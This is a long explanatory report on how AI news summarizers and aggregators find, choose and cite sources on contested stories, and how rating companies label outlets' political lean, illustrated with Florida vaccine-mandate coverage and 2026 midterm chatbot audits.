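# How an AI summarizing contested news should choose which sources represent each side

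## How an AI news summary is made and where sources are chosen

An AI news summary is a short account of an event, written by a language model from several news articles. Computer scientists call this task multi-document summarization. News aggregators, which are sites that collect other publishers' articles, produce such summaries in bulk, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write them on request.

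*The Business of Balance* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a page on the news aggregator Ground News. On the afternoon of 3 September 2025, the site's top headline was "Florida becomes first state to end all vaccine mandates for schools". It appeared without an outlet's name, alongside a few AI-generated bullet points and a blue, white and red graph labelled "bias distribution". The page grouped 69 articles under the headline. Outlets that Ground News places in the centre, such as CNBC, supplied 55% of them, left-leaning outlets such as the AP 37%, and right-leaning ones such as the New York Post 5%. Ground News takes these labels from three outside rating companies. It draws on more than 40,000 outlets and publishes about 30,000 AI summaries on an average day, so software and fixed rules must make most of the choices.

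Only a minority of people get news from AI. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% of respondents, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source. Use is not rising in the UK or the US, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. Among people who do get news this way, 35% told the Reuters Institute that one reason is to compile stories from different outlets, which is the task this report covers. Many of them do not regularly open the originals. In the 27 markets where the institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through to the source, which is roughly four users in nine.

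### Outlets, leans and sides

An outlet is a news organisation or site, as distinct from a single article. Its lean rating places it on a scale from left to right. Its reliability rating is a separate label or score for accuracy and journalistic practice. Outlets anywhere on the left-right scale can report accurately or badly. Ground News shows everyone the lean labels but charges for the reliability ratings, which it calls "factuality". CJR objected that most readers therefore see a story only through the split between left and right coverage, and that how much an article differs from other coverage doesn't show whether it is true.

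A side is a position in a dispute and need not match a political camp. In Florida, one side wanted to keep school vaccine mandates and the other wanted to end them, a dispute partly about evidence and partly about values. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, backed ending them. But the Republican speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, refused to bring the matter to the floor in April 2026, according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*. A Republican state senator, Gayle Harrell, called a related bill "dangerous". A system that used right-leaning outlets to represent one side and left-leaning outlets to represent the other would not account for either legislator.

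### From search to citation

An AI news summary begins when an aggregator sorts incoming articles into stories or a chatbot turns a user's question into a search.

**Grouping.** According to its *Frequently asked questions*, Ground News gathers every article about a recent event and sorts the coverage by lean, factuality, ownership, place and time. Its software has to separate one event from the next, and the bar's split between left, centre and right depends on where it draws that line. Ground News had a second page on the same Florida announcement, *School vaccine rules are not like slavery*, which grew out of a fact-check of the state surgeon general's remarks. That page had four articles, and 75% of the sources leaned left. A reader who landed there would think mainly the left was covering the announcement. On the main page, which had 69 articles, the centre had the largest share.

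Google works in a similar order. In its account of how news works on its products, Google says its systems first identify the major stories of the moment, based mainly on what publishers are writing about, and then select articles for each one.

**Searching.** In a chatbot, the language model first chooses whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a manual for developers who build products on Claude, recent events prompt a search and established facts do not. If the model searches, it then writes the query. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower queries after looking at the first results. ChatGPT can also use stored information about the user. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones. OpenAI gives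 no political example, but stored information could also lead ChatGPT to run different searches for two people asking about the same news story.

Google's AI search features send out several related queries at once, a technique called query fan-out. Google gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, where the queries might include one about herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals. The range of queries matters more on a contested story, because a set that covers measles risk but not parental choice will bring back different reporting from a set that covers both.

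In the retrieval step, a search engine returns the candidate pool, which is the set of articles on a story from which the system will choose its sources. The company that runs the search engine has the most influence over this pool. For business and education users of ChatGPT, that may be Microsoft, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as a source of web results. The company that builds the product can narrow the pool. Anthropic, for example, lets developers list either permitted or blocked sites and cap the number of searches. Publishers also affect the pool, because OpenAI requires a site to admit its crawler, the program that collects pages, before the site is eligible to appear.

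Failures in finding sources account for most factual errors, at least on simple questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions, each drawn from a BBC article published the same day. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 71.5% arose because the chatbot found no adequate source or found a different article with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. The chatbots also used different outlets for the same questions. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts crawlers.

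The test had one correct answer per question, so it measured accuracy rather than balance, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. It still gives some reason to worry about the pool of candidate sources. If a chatbot mostly reports what it retrieves faithfully, a lopsided pool will tend to produce a lopsided summary, without any misreading that would reveal the problem.

The search engine ranks the pool. Google says it ranks news using factors including relevance, location, prominence, authoritativeness, freshness, usability and the user's interests, and that its algorithms are not designed to use political leaning. Ignoring political leaning rules out one kind of favouritism but does not produce balance. If right-leaning outlets publish one in twenty articles on a story, a ranking that ignores leaning is not designed to raise their share, and the top few results may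 include none of them.

**Choosing.** A person or a rule then decides which of the ranked articles the model will read. According to Ground News' *How We're Using AI to Help You See the Full Story* (2023), its Frames feature typically took two influential and well-read sources each from the left, centre and right for each story. On the Florida story, that rule would have used at least half of the right-leaning articles and about one in twenty of those from the centre. Ground News describes another feature, the Ground Summary, as highlighting the key points from all the articles on a story. If each article counted equally, right-leaning outlets would supply 5% of the material for the Florida summary, compared with a third under the Frames rule.

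In a chatbot, the language model often selects the sources itself. With recent versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write and run a short program that filters search results before it reads them. The filter is meant to keep relevant material and reduce the amount of computation. Whether a second side counts as relevant depends on the user's question, the developer's instructions and the model's training.

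**Writing.** The model turns the chosen articles into prose. Automating this step doesn't remove editorial decisions, because people design the system. Rajan, Asnani and Singh (2023) argued in *Shaping Political Discourse using multi-source News Summarization* that automatic summaries are "completely unbiased" because they involve no editorial touch. Their own system picks out sentences that make arguments, groups them by theme, and in one version keeps only the sentence closest to each group's average. They expected this to protect a summary even when 90% of the sources lean one way, because every theme is included however many articles raise it. This may work, but they made an editorial decision when they designed the system to give a theme from one article the same space as a theme from nine.

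The instructions given to the model matter as much as the choice of sources. For Frames, Ground News did not ask for neutral summaries of the left, centre and right articles, because it wanted readers to see how each group framed the story. At AllSides, an older aggregator that also sorts news by political lean, AI tools can select articles and draft a roundup, which editors then review, verify, edit and publish.

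The Florida headline was wrong even with 69 articles available, because Florida had not ended its mandates. On the same day, Bloomberg Law's *Florida Takes Steps to End All Vaccine Mandates in the State* (2025) reported that the state was "taking steps" to do so. Ending some of the requirements took a vote of the legislature, as KFF Health News explained, and the effort there had stalled by the end of April 2026. The health department could drop four others (chickenpox, hepatitis B, pneumococcal disease and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b) by changing its own rules, but a legal petition held up that change in October, according to *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates* (Pedersen, 2026). On 7 December 2026, fifteen months after the headline, Florida was still one hearing away from removing the four, as *Despite warnings, Florida is one hearing away* (Bransden, 2026)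 reported. Errors of this type, in which a chatbot drops a qualifier such as "proposed" and reports a plan as a fact, made up 1.5% of the errors in a test by Suzgun and colleagues. Adding outlets from the left or the right does not prevent this error, since outlets of every lean can describe a plan as though it were already law.

In the last step, the system cites its sources. Anthropic's tool links passages of an answer to a web address, a page title and up to 150 characters of the cited text, so a reader can compare the answer with that text. OpenAI warns that citations in ChatGPT can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open them.

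An AI summary may also cite fewer sources than it used. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 14,000 chatbot answers from March and April 2025. They found that Sonar, Perplexity's search model, visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Those systems are old by now, and the numbers may have changed, but anyone who judges a summary's balance by counting the outlets it cites still counts only the sources the system discloses.

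### Balanced sources and neutral wording

Balance of inputs and neutrality of wording are easy to confuse, but a summary can have either without the other. Balance of inputs concerns how the source articles divide among the sides or leans, while neutrality of wording concerns whether the summary's language favours one side.

Suppose a system reads two articles each from left, centre and right outlets on the Florida announcement and writes: "Florida is at last freeing families from vaccine mandates. Health officials are clinging to the old rules." The sources are evenly split, but the words "at last", "freeing" and "clinging" all favour ending the mandates.

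Now suppose an AI reads six articles, all from left-leaning outlets, and writes: "Florida's surgeon general said the state will work to end all school vaccine mandates. Public health experts criticised the plan." None of the language is loaded, but the summary leaves out the surgeon general's stated reason, that government has no business telling people what to put in their bodies. A careful reader can catch the slant in the first summary from its wording, but would have to know the story from somewhere else to notice what is missing from the second.

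## Which articles the system finds in the first place

A rule for choosing sources can pick only from the articles the search returned. On the main Florida page, right-leaning outlets supplied 5% of the articles. If a chatbot retrieved ten articles at random from a story with that mix, the chance that none came from the right would be about 60% (0.95 to the power of ten). A rule like the one Ground News used for Frames needs two articles per lean, and the chance of finding at least two from the right would be about 9%. Search engines don't draw at random, but this estimate suggests that retrieving more articles would help only slowly. The chatbot would need 45 articles for a 90% chance of finding at least one from the right, and 77 for the same chance of finding at least two.

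A lopsided pool also weakens a rule that seems to have worked. If a search returns thirty articles from left-leaning outlets and two from right-leaning ones, the system can pick the best two of thirty for the left but has to use both of the articles it found for the right. A reader may then conclude that the right has the weaker case, when the system only had fewer of its articles to choose from. A second search aimed at the missing side takes less work than gathering a pool of 77 articles, but the model or its developer has to notice that a side is missing and know which search terms would find it.

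### The wording of the search

In *Inside AI’s election news diet*, an audit published in the newsletter Free Systems, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) recorded what five AI models searched for, read and cited before the US midterm elections. Every day from 17 October to 3 November, they asked each model the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races. The audit covers more than 15,750 answers, about five per model, per race, per day.

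Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote. The difference matters for balance because a search for polls mostly finds articles about who is winning. A system could divide those articles evenly between left and right outlets and still leave out what either candidate proposes.

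The user's wording also changes which articles the system finds. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races. Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the study from the firm Dewey Digital. The researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and added questions that reflected the main attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races.

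On the attack questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%. Local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets, social media and fact-checkers also gained. Gardner attributes the shift to the question rather than to the product that answered it. Some of the shift is reasonable, since an encyclopedia may have little on a fresh accusation. But a voter who asks about an attack advert they have just seen will get an answer based on different sources than a voter who asks what the candidate stands for. The study had no matching questions about attacks on Republicans, so it doesn't show whether those would change the mix of sources in the same way.

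A request for a recommendation may also bring in voter guides and campaign groups' sites. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a test in which the research studio Convovo told Grok and GPT to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. The results also included nonpartisan reference sites.

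When Miyazaki and Thompson asked their open-ended question that same autumn, Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. The two tests differed in more than wording, and one ranked only news outlets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the question. But many voter guides have titles close to "who should I vote for", so a search engine that matches words will tend to find them.

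The language of the question also matters. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, Dewey Digital asked four of its questions in both English and Spanish. On voting rules, the products refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% of the time in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish.

A developer can make the search results depend less on the user's phrasing by having the model write a separate query for each side before it reads any results. If the model reads results first, it will tend to use their vocabulary in its later queries.

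### What different chatbots find

Miyazaki and Thompson found that most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common when answering the same question on the same day. Each model also used a different news outlet most often: the AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

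An overlap of under 10% probably overstates how much the underlying reporting differs. Yahoo republishes other organisations' articles, so if GPT cites an AP story on the AP's own site and Claude cites the same story on Yahoo, the two answers appear to have different sources. Yahoo's prominence also makes it harder to balance sources by lean, because a label for Yahoo describes the site as a whole, and the article may come from a publisher with a different lean. To represent sides properly, a system should look up whoever wrote the article rather than the site that hosts it.

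The models also differed in the type of source they cited. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited government or campaign sites. More than half of its citations went to news, and Wikipedia and polls were also prominent.

A campaign site gives a candidate's position in the candidate's own words, but no journalist has checked it. A journalist may have checked the claims in a news article, but the reporter has already chosen which of the candidate's arguments to include. A rule that balances left and right outlets would not cover much of what GPT cites, because lean ratings for news outlets don't include election offices or campaigns.

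News is also a minority of citations in Gardner's larger sample, where local and regional outlets supplied 17% and national outlets 10.8%. Her questions were about elections, which official pages and candidate profiles also cover. Answers about a breaking story would probably cite more news.

The mix of sources can also change quickly. Over the whole study, social media supplied 6% of citations and campaign websites 4.6%. In October, the products cited social media far less, especially Instagram, and cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. An audit of a chatbot's sources can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if users keep asking the same questions.

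### The mix in ordinary news aggregators

News aggregators show which articles a system might find before a language model helps select them. AllSides counted the articles on three aggregators in 2025. For *Bing News Bias Analysis, 2025*, Weinzierl and Mastrine (2025) collected headlines at about 10 a.m. Eastern time each day for two weeks and looked up AllSides' label for each outlet. They did the same for two news apps in *NewsBreak Bias Analysis, 2025* and *SmartNews Bias Analysis, 2025*. All three counts cover sections that are much the same for most users.

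| Aggregator | Articles | Left | Centre | Right | Unrated | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing News, September 2025 | 177 | 72% | 22% | 5% | 2% | 2 of 38 |
| NewsBreak, December 2025 | 140 | 60% | 8% | 21% | 11% | 2 of 22 |
| SmartNews, December 2025 | 280 | 29% | 34% | 8% | 30% | 10 of 120 |

Rounding explains why some rows don't add up to 100%.

The 5% of Bing News articles that lean right amounts to about nine articles in two weeks, across all subjects. A system required to find two right-leaning articles on the same story would almost never succeed there. In the Top Stories section, which Microsoft's editors choose, the right's share was only 2%. Bing's search results draw on a much larger index, so we can't infer from these news page figures what ChatGPT gets when it uses Bing.

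NewsBreak looks more mixed, and its right-leaning share had risen from 8% in 2023, but all of its right-leaning articles came from Fox News and Fox Business. A system could take two of them and still have only one company's view of the story. Not all of the articles were political, either. Weinzierl and Mastrine label each article by its outlet and ignore its content, so a Fox News report on a disputed catch in an American football game counts as right-leaning, just as its report on a Senate health care vote does. Counting this way can make a pool look more politically varied than it is.

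The unrated outlets are hardest to interpret on SmartNews, where they supplied 30% of the articles. Leaving them out raises the left's share from 29% to about 41%, the centre's from 34% to 48% and the right's from 8% to 11%. Almost every article in the Politics section came from a rated outlet, but about half of those in the World section did not. On NewsBreak, many of the unrated outlets were sports sites such as ESPN, which a political summary can safely ignore. SmartNews's top stories included unrated celebrity and entertainment sites, but some of these ran political news, such as Unilad's article about President Trump removing Martin Luther King Day from a national parks calendar. A system that drops unrated outlets would lose such articles, but if it keeps them, it has no rating to show which way they lean.

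The percentages also depend on AllSides' labels, which it bases mainly on surveys and panel reviews. Ground News places CNBC in the centre, for instance, while AllSides rates it Lean Left. In 2024 AllSides moved the AP from Lean Left to Left. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Bing's Top Stories from outlets labelled Left rose from 4% to 18%. The AP supplied 14% of articles in 2025, so the new label could explain nearly all of the rise. If AllSides had put the AP in the centre, the left's overall share would have been about 14 points lower.

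AllSides has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells bias audits to news companies and its feed competes with the aggregators it counted. It says its analysis is descriptive and takes no position on whether the imbalance is deliberate. The counts also have no baseline. If right-leaning outlets publish far fewer articles than left-leaning ones, an aggregator that picked at random would also show few articles from the right. A developer can therefore use the counts to see the mix of articles in the pool, but not to determine whether the aggregator's selection caused the imbalance.

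### Paywalls, blocked crawlers and licences

Publishers can keep their articles out of a chatbot's search results, usually by naming its crawler in a file called robots.txt. The file lists where a crawler may not go but does not block it. A publisher can allow one company's crawler and refuse another's. OpenAI also uses separate crawlers for training and for search, so a newspaper can withhold its text from training and still appear in ChatGPT's results. These choices help explain why chatbots find different articles, and probably why Grok often cited the BBC while Claude never did.

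*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, says that premium newspapers in the United States and other democracies usually sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers. It contrasts them with state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China. If one of those governments is a party to a dispute, the pool of articles could be especially lopsided, with the government's account free to read and much of the independent reporting out of reach.

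A paywall does not always keep an outlet out, though. The New York Times sells subscriptions and was still the news outlet Grok used most. The Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, which also charge readers, were among the five most common outlets on Bing News. But if a system can read only the headline and opening lines of a paywalled article, it may miss the other side's reply, which reporters often put further down. It may also find a free site's rewrite instead of the original, and then it will judge the lean and reliability of that site rather than those of the original outlet.

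Whether blocking tilts the pool to the left or the right depends on which outlets block. AllSides rates the Washington Post on the left, the Wall Street Journal's news pages in the centre and Fox News, most of whose articles are free online, on the right. By these ratings, if subscription newspapers disappeared from the pool and free sites remained, the left and centre would lose more than the right. Three large outlets are too few to settle the question, which would require counting blocked crawlers across several hundred rated outlets. The loss of original reporting is more predictable, because the newspapers that charge for access are often the ones that did the reporting.

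A licence can undo the effect of a paywall or a block, because the AI company pays the publisher for permission to use its articles on agreed terms. The AP, the news outlet GPT used most, agreed in 2023 to license part of its archive to OpenAI. The licence may not explain why GPT used the AP so often, since many other outlets republish AP stories and the AP puts them on its own site, so a search engine would find them easily without any agreement. A better test of whether licences raise citations would track how often a chatbot cited an outlet before and after it signed one, and compare the change with similar outlets that had not signed. If licences do raise citations, the publishers large enough to negotiate one will tend to represent each side, and small outlets will make up a smaller share of citations whatever their political leaning.

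### Sites built to be cited

While some publishers keep crawlers out, others want their pages to be found, including political groups that run websites resembling local newspapers, which journalists call "pink slime" sites. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) investigated one, the California Courier. Its Facebook page promises statewide and local news and says "Our mission is transparency", but its website does not name its owner. The Markup connected it to the Lincoln Club, a conservative group with earlier links to similar "local" sites around the country. Neither the group nor the site's writers answered questions about the site's origins.

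NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, tested whether chatbots cite partisan news sites. Its analysts put election questions to seven chatbots, using prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer labelled a cited site as partisan. Thirteen answers (7.7%) named a partisan site in their text and no other source. The analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises them.

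ChatGPT cited a partisan site most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Copilot and Perplexity were at 54.2%, Claude at 50%, Gemini at 41.7% and Meta AI at 37.5%. These percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 and Grok in seven. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the other five could easily change with another set of questions.

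The headline figure is likely to be higher than a random sample of voters' questions would give, because the prompts involved sites that NewsGuard had already identified. NewsGuard also benefits from public concern about the problem, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the analysts' claim that voters receive "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", but the audit measured which sites the answers cited, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of the answers' wording with the sites' own.

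In Gardner's study, partisan outlets made up only 8.3% of citations, even on the attack questions. The two studies' results are compatible, though, because they count different things. Answers in her sample had about ten citations on average, so if the partisan ones were scattered at random, nearly 60% of answers would contain at least one. Her category may also include openly partisan outlets, which a reader has a better chance of recognising. Together, the studies suggest that partisan sites are a small part of most answers but appear in a large share of them.

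Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of NewsGuard's answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, although the prompts involved six of each. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. If that explains the gap, a political group can increase its share of the pool by publishing more, and it would benefit from any rule that allocates places by volume of coverage. The two percentages also add up to the total of 48.2%, so no answer cited partisan sites from both camps.

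Foreign governments use similar methods. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media and adapt their pages to rank well in search engines. Often their main purpose is to get false claims into AI models.

Lean ratings offer little protection against a new site, because a rating company needs time to find and assess it. Someone registered the web address of a site called The Alaska Independent on 30 May 2026, about five months before Alaska's Senate election. According to Novaknown, the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local news organisation, identified American Independent Media as the group behind the site. The Juneau Independent also linked another new title, The Alaska Navigator, to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group.

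A system using only the names could have classified all three as local papers. A developer could make it check who owns a site and when its web address was registered, and name the owner in the summary. Excluding every unrated outlet would be simpler, but it would also shut out genuine local newspapers that no company has rated.

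## How outlets are rated left, centre or right

Ground News gets its lean labels from three American companies. All three give each outlet a number on a scale from left to right, but they measure different things. AllSides rates how an outlet's coverage looks to people with different politics. Ad Fontes Media scores individual articles against a written guide and averages the results. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) mostly scores the ideology an outlet promotes.

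### Surveys and panels

AllSides' main tools are a blind survey and an expert panel. For the survey, its staff take ten pieces of content from an outlet (top headlines from two days and its main stories on two national events) and remove anything that would identify the source. People who have stated their own politics then rate the content from left to right. AllSides averages the ratings within each political group and then averages the groups, so a group doesn't get more weight by having more respondents.

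AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025) reports a survey of 438 people. Every political group rated MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) as Left and CBS News as Lean Left, but the groups split over the other three. People on the right rated The Hill Lean Left, while people on the left and in the centre rated it Center. People on the right rated The Daily Wire, a conservative site, Lean Right, and the other groups rated it Right. Those furthest left rated Newsweek Center, and everyone else rated it Lean Left. For these three outlets, people whose politics were closer to the outlet's tended to place it nearer the centre.

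The Hill's overall score was −1.15, just past the −1.00 where Lean Left begins, so a slightly different mix of respondents could have changed its label. AllSides describes its ratings as the average judgement of all Americans, but Poynter (2021) reported that it finds its unpaid respondents through its own newsletter, website and social media accounts. Averaging by group corrects for having too many people from one side, but not for the possibility that people who follow a company devoted to media bias see more bias than other people do.

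In an AllSides editorial review, a panel from the left, centre and right reads an outlet's coverage with the branding visible and discusses it. Each member then scores the outlet from −6 to +6. AllSides averages the scores within each group and then across the three groups, but the panel can replace the result if everyone present agrees on another number. Scores within one point of zero count as Center, those from one to three points away as Lean Left or Lean Right, and those further out as Left or Right.

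Visitors to AllSides can also vote on whether they agree with an outlet's rating. The votes don't change the rating, but AllSides often reviews an outlet again when many people disagree. Voters know which outlet they are judging, so their votes partly reflect its reputation.

### Scoring articles

At Ad Fontes, three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, read the same article and separately score it from −42 (left) to +42 (right). They consider which positions the article advocates, how it describes issues and opponents, and what it includes or leaves out. If the three scores fall within eight points of each other, the company averages them. If not, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If they still disagree, the article goes to a second panel.

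*Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) ties this scale to the positions of American politicians. The median leaders of the two main parties mark the boundary between "strong" and "hyper-partisan" bias, and the most extreme elected officials mark the next boundary outward. Articles within six points of zero fall in the middle.

Ad Fontes requires at least 15 rated articles per outlet, which staff choose by how prominently the site displays them. The outlet's overall score is a weighted average in which articles further from zero count for more, though the company keeps the exact formula private. Ad Fontes rates opinion pieces as well as news, and Otero and colleagues say that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal lean left and right largely because of their opinion sections. The score is therefore a poor guide for a summary built only from news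 reports. A Wall Street Journal news story could be chosen to represent the right because of opinion columns that the summary does not use. AllSides rates the Journal's news pages separately and puts them in the centre.

Ad Fontes also uses a machine learning model, trained on its analysts' scores, to rate about 150,000 articles a day from outlets the analysts have already covered. On average, the model's scores differ from the analysts' by about four points, while the analysts' own scores have a standard deviation of about three. A four-point error hardly matters for an article at −20, but the model could easily score an article beyond −6, on the left, when analysts would put it at −4, in the middle. The public chart uses only human ratings, according to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, and business customers can buy the version that includes AI ratings.

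### Scoring an outlet's ideology

MBFC gives an outlet four scores from −10 to +10 and combines them:

lean = 0.35 × economic views + 0.35 × social views + 0.15 × balance of news reports + 0.15 × editorial bias

Media Bias/Fact Check's (MBFC) *Methodology* gives the example of an outlet that scores −2.5 for economic views, −7.5 for social views, −5 for its news reports and 0 for its editorials. Its overall score is about −4.25, which falls in the Left-Center range of −2.0 to −4.9. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and the site's main editor has the final say. MBFC does not use AI to rate outlets.

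Under this formula, news reports and editorials can account for at most three points of an outlet's score, however slanted they are. The rest depends on the economic and social views the outlet promotes. The formula suits a magazine with a political programme better than a news agency, which supplies reports to other outlets and has no such programme.

### The Associated Press at all three companies

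The AP is a useful test because outlets across American media carry its reports, and the three companies rate it differently.

| Company | Scale | AP's score | Label | Nearest change of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides, May 2026 | −6 to +6 | −2.93 | Lean Left | Left at −3.00 |
| Ad Fontes, 2026 | −42 to +42 | −2.59 | Middle | Left of the middle at −6 |
| MBFC, April 2026 | −10 to +10 | −2.1 | Left-Center | Least Biased at −1.9 |

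AllSides still listed the AP as Left in its 2025 chart update, but changed the rating to Lean Left after a panel of six reviewed the agency in May 2026, according to AllSides' *AP's Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026). The two panellists from the left gave the AP −2.5 and −2.2, and the two from the right each gave −3.0. One panellist from the centre gave −4.2, the most left-wing score, according to AllSides' *Associated Press*. The panel's average was −2.98, which implies that the other centre panellist gave about −3.0. Four of the six therefore placed the AP in Left, but the average fell in Lean Left.

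AllSides then combined this result with its ratings from the previous two years, which moved the AP's score from −3.02 to −2.93 and put it in a new category. Two blind surveys about two months apart in late 2024 had given the AP −3.72 and −2.03, a gap nearly twenty times as large as that change. AllSides calls the change statistically negligible, and it doesn't affect the company's own news feed, which gives a third of its places to Left and Lean Left outlets combined.

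MBFC's score of −2.1 is harder to explain. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Associated Press (AP News)* bases the label on left-leaning wording in news stories and frequent fact-checks of conservatives. Both reasons seem to belong in the two categories that count for 15% each. To reach −2.1 from those categories alone, the AP would have to average −7 in both, which is close to what MBFC calls strong left reporting. Yet the same page describes the AP's voice as usually neutral when reporting on conservatives. Some of the score probably comes from the economic and social categories, which are hard to apply to a news agency.

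Ground News averages the three companies' ratings. To put the AP's scores on one scale, each can be divided by the distance from the centre to the end of that company's scale. This gives −0.49 for AllSides, −0.06 for Ad Fontes and −0.21 for MBFC, which average −0.25. If the range from −1 to +1 is split into seven equal steps, the centre ends at −0.14 and the next step at −0.43, so the AP leans left. Averaging the labels gives the same answer. If the centre counts as 0 and each step to the left as −1, the AP gets −1, 0 and −1, which average −0.67 and round to −1. Both results fit what CJR saw in September 2025, when Ground News counted the AP as left-leaning.

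However, a small change in one score can change the average of the labels. If MBFC moved the AP from −2.1 to −1.9, the AP's label would become Least Biased, and the average of the three labels would be −0.33, which rounds to the centre. The same change would move the average of the scores by less than 0.01. Anyone combining ratings should therefore average the scores first and then apply a label.

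Suppose a system that prefers widely read outlets is summarising the Florida vaccine announcement, using two articles each from the left, centre and right. If it uses AllSides' label, the AP takes one of the left's two places, leaving one for an outlet that argues for keeping the mandates. If it uses Ad Fontes' label, the AP counts as centre, and the left has room for two such outlets. The right has two articles either way, but the case for keeping the mandates could be noticeably stronger in the second summary.

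Like the stories that Yahoo republishes, AP reports can appear under other outlets' names. In the summer of 2025, an AllSides panel audited a local outlet that republished AP stories and found that the AP stories contributed significantly to the outlet's left-leaning rating.

### Inferring lean from audiences or language

Academic researchers often estimate lean without asking anyone to judge an outlet. Some use its audience. Bakshy and colleagues, for example, scored websites by the politics of the Facebook users who shared articles from them. This works for any site that enough people share, including sites that no rating company has reviewed. But it measures who likes an outlet, which may depend more on the subjects it covers or the region it serves than on how it treats a dispute. It would also work badly for the AP, since many people read AP reports on other sites.

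Another method compares an outlet's language with that of politicians. Gentzkow and Shapiro's version uses the words of Democratic and Republican members of Congress. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a foundation for later work. A newspaper that wrote "death tax" would look more Republican than one that wrote "estate tax". AllSides' panellists similarly treat the AP's choice of "anti-abortion" over "pro-life" as a sign of left-wing bias. The method can go wrong when a reporter quotes one party at length to challenge it, because the quotations still contain that party's phrases.

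*MediaRank* (2019) used sentiment instead, measuring how positively or negatively outlets wrote about people and groups associated with each party. Among the outlets with the clearest lean, its results agreed with MBFC's labels except for Sky News. Those outlets were the easiest to classify, and the method would be less reliable near the centre. A scandal in one party would also make accurate coverage of the scandal look biased.

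Researchers have also estimated the lean of television channels from the political donations of their guests. By that measure, Fox News, MSNBC and CNN all moved right after the 2016 election. When Dutta and colleagues measured what people said on air, Fox News moved right, but MSNBC and CNN moved sharply left. A channel can invite more conservatives while being more critical of them. Language is the better guide for a summary because the model works from the text.

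### How well the ratings agree

Most evidence on agreement between the rating companies is indirect. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) started with MBFC's labels, which covered only 951 of the 3,082 British and American outlets in its search results. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled another 307. The author checked a random tenth of those, about 31 outlets. Each was either a sports outlet with no political lean or one whose GPT-4o label matched the label from AllSides or Ad Fontes. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and GPT-4o may have learned the companies' ratings from the web during training.

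The choice of rating company can also affect a study's results. *The Information Ecosystem of Online Groups with Anti- and Pro-vaccine Views* (2021) tested whether a site's lean correlated with its popularity among anti-vaccine Facebook groups. With MBFC's labels for 961 sites, the correlation was a weak 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With AllSides' labels for 191 sites, it was a moderate 0.47. Part of the gap may come from the sites rather than the labels, since MBFC covered five times as many. Comparing only the sites that both companies had rated would separate the two explanations.

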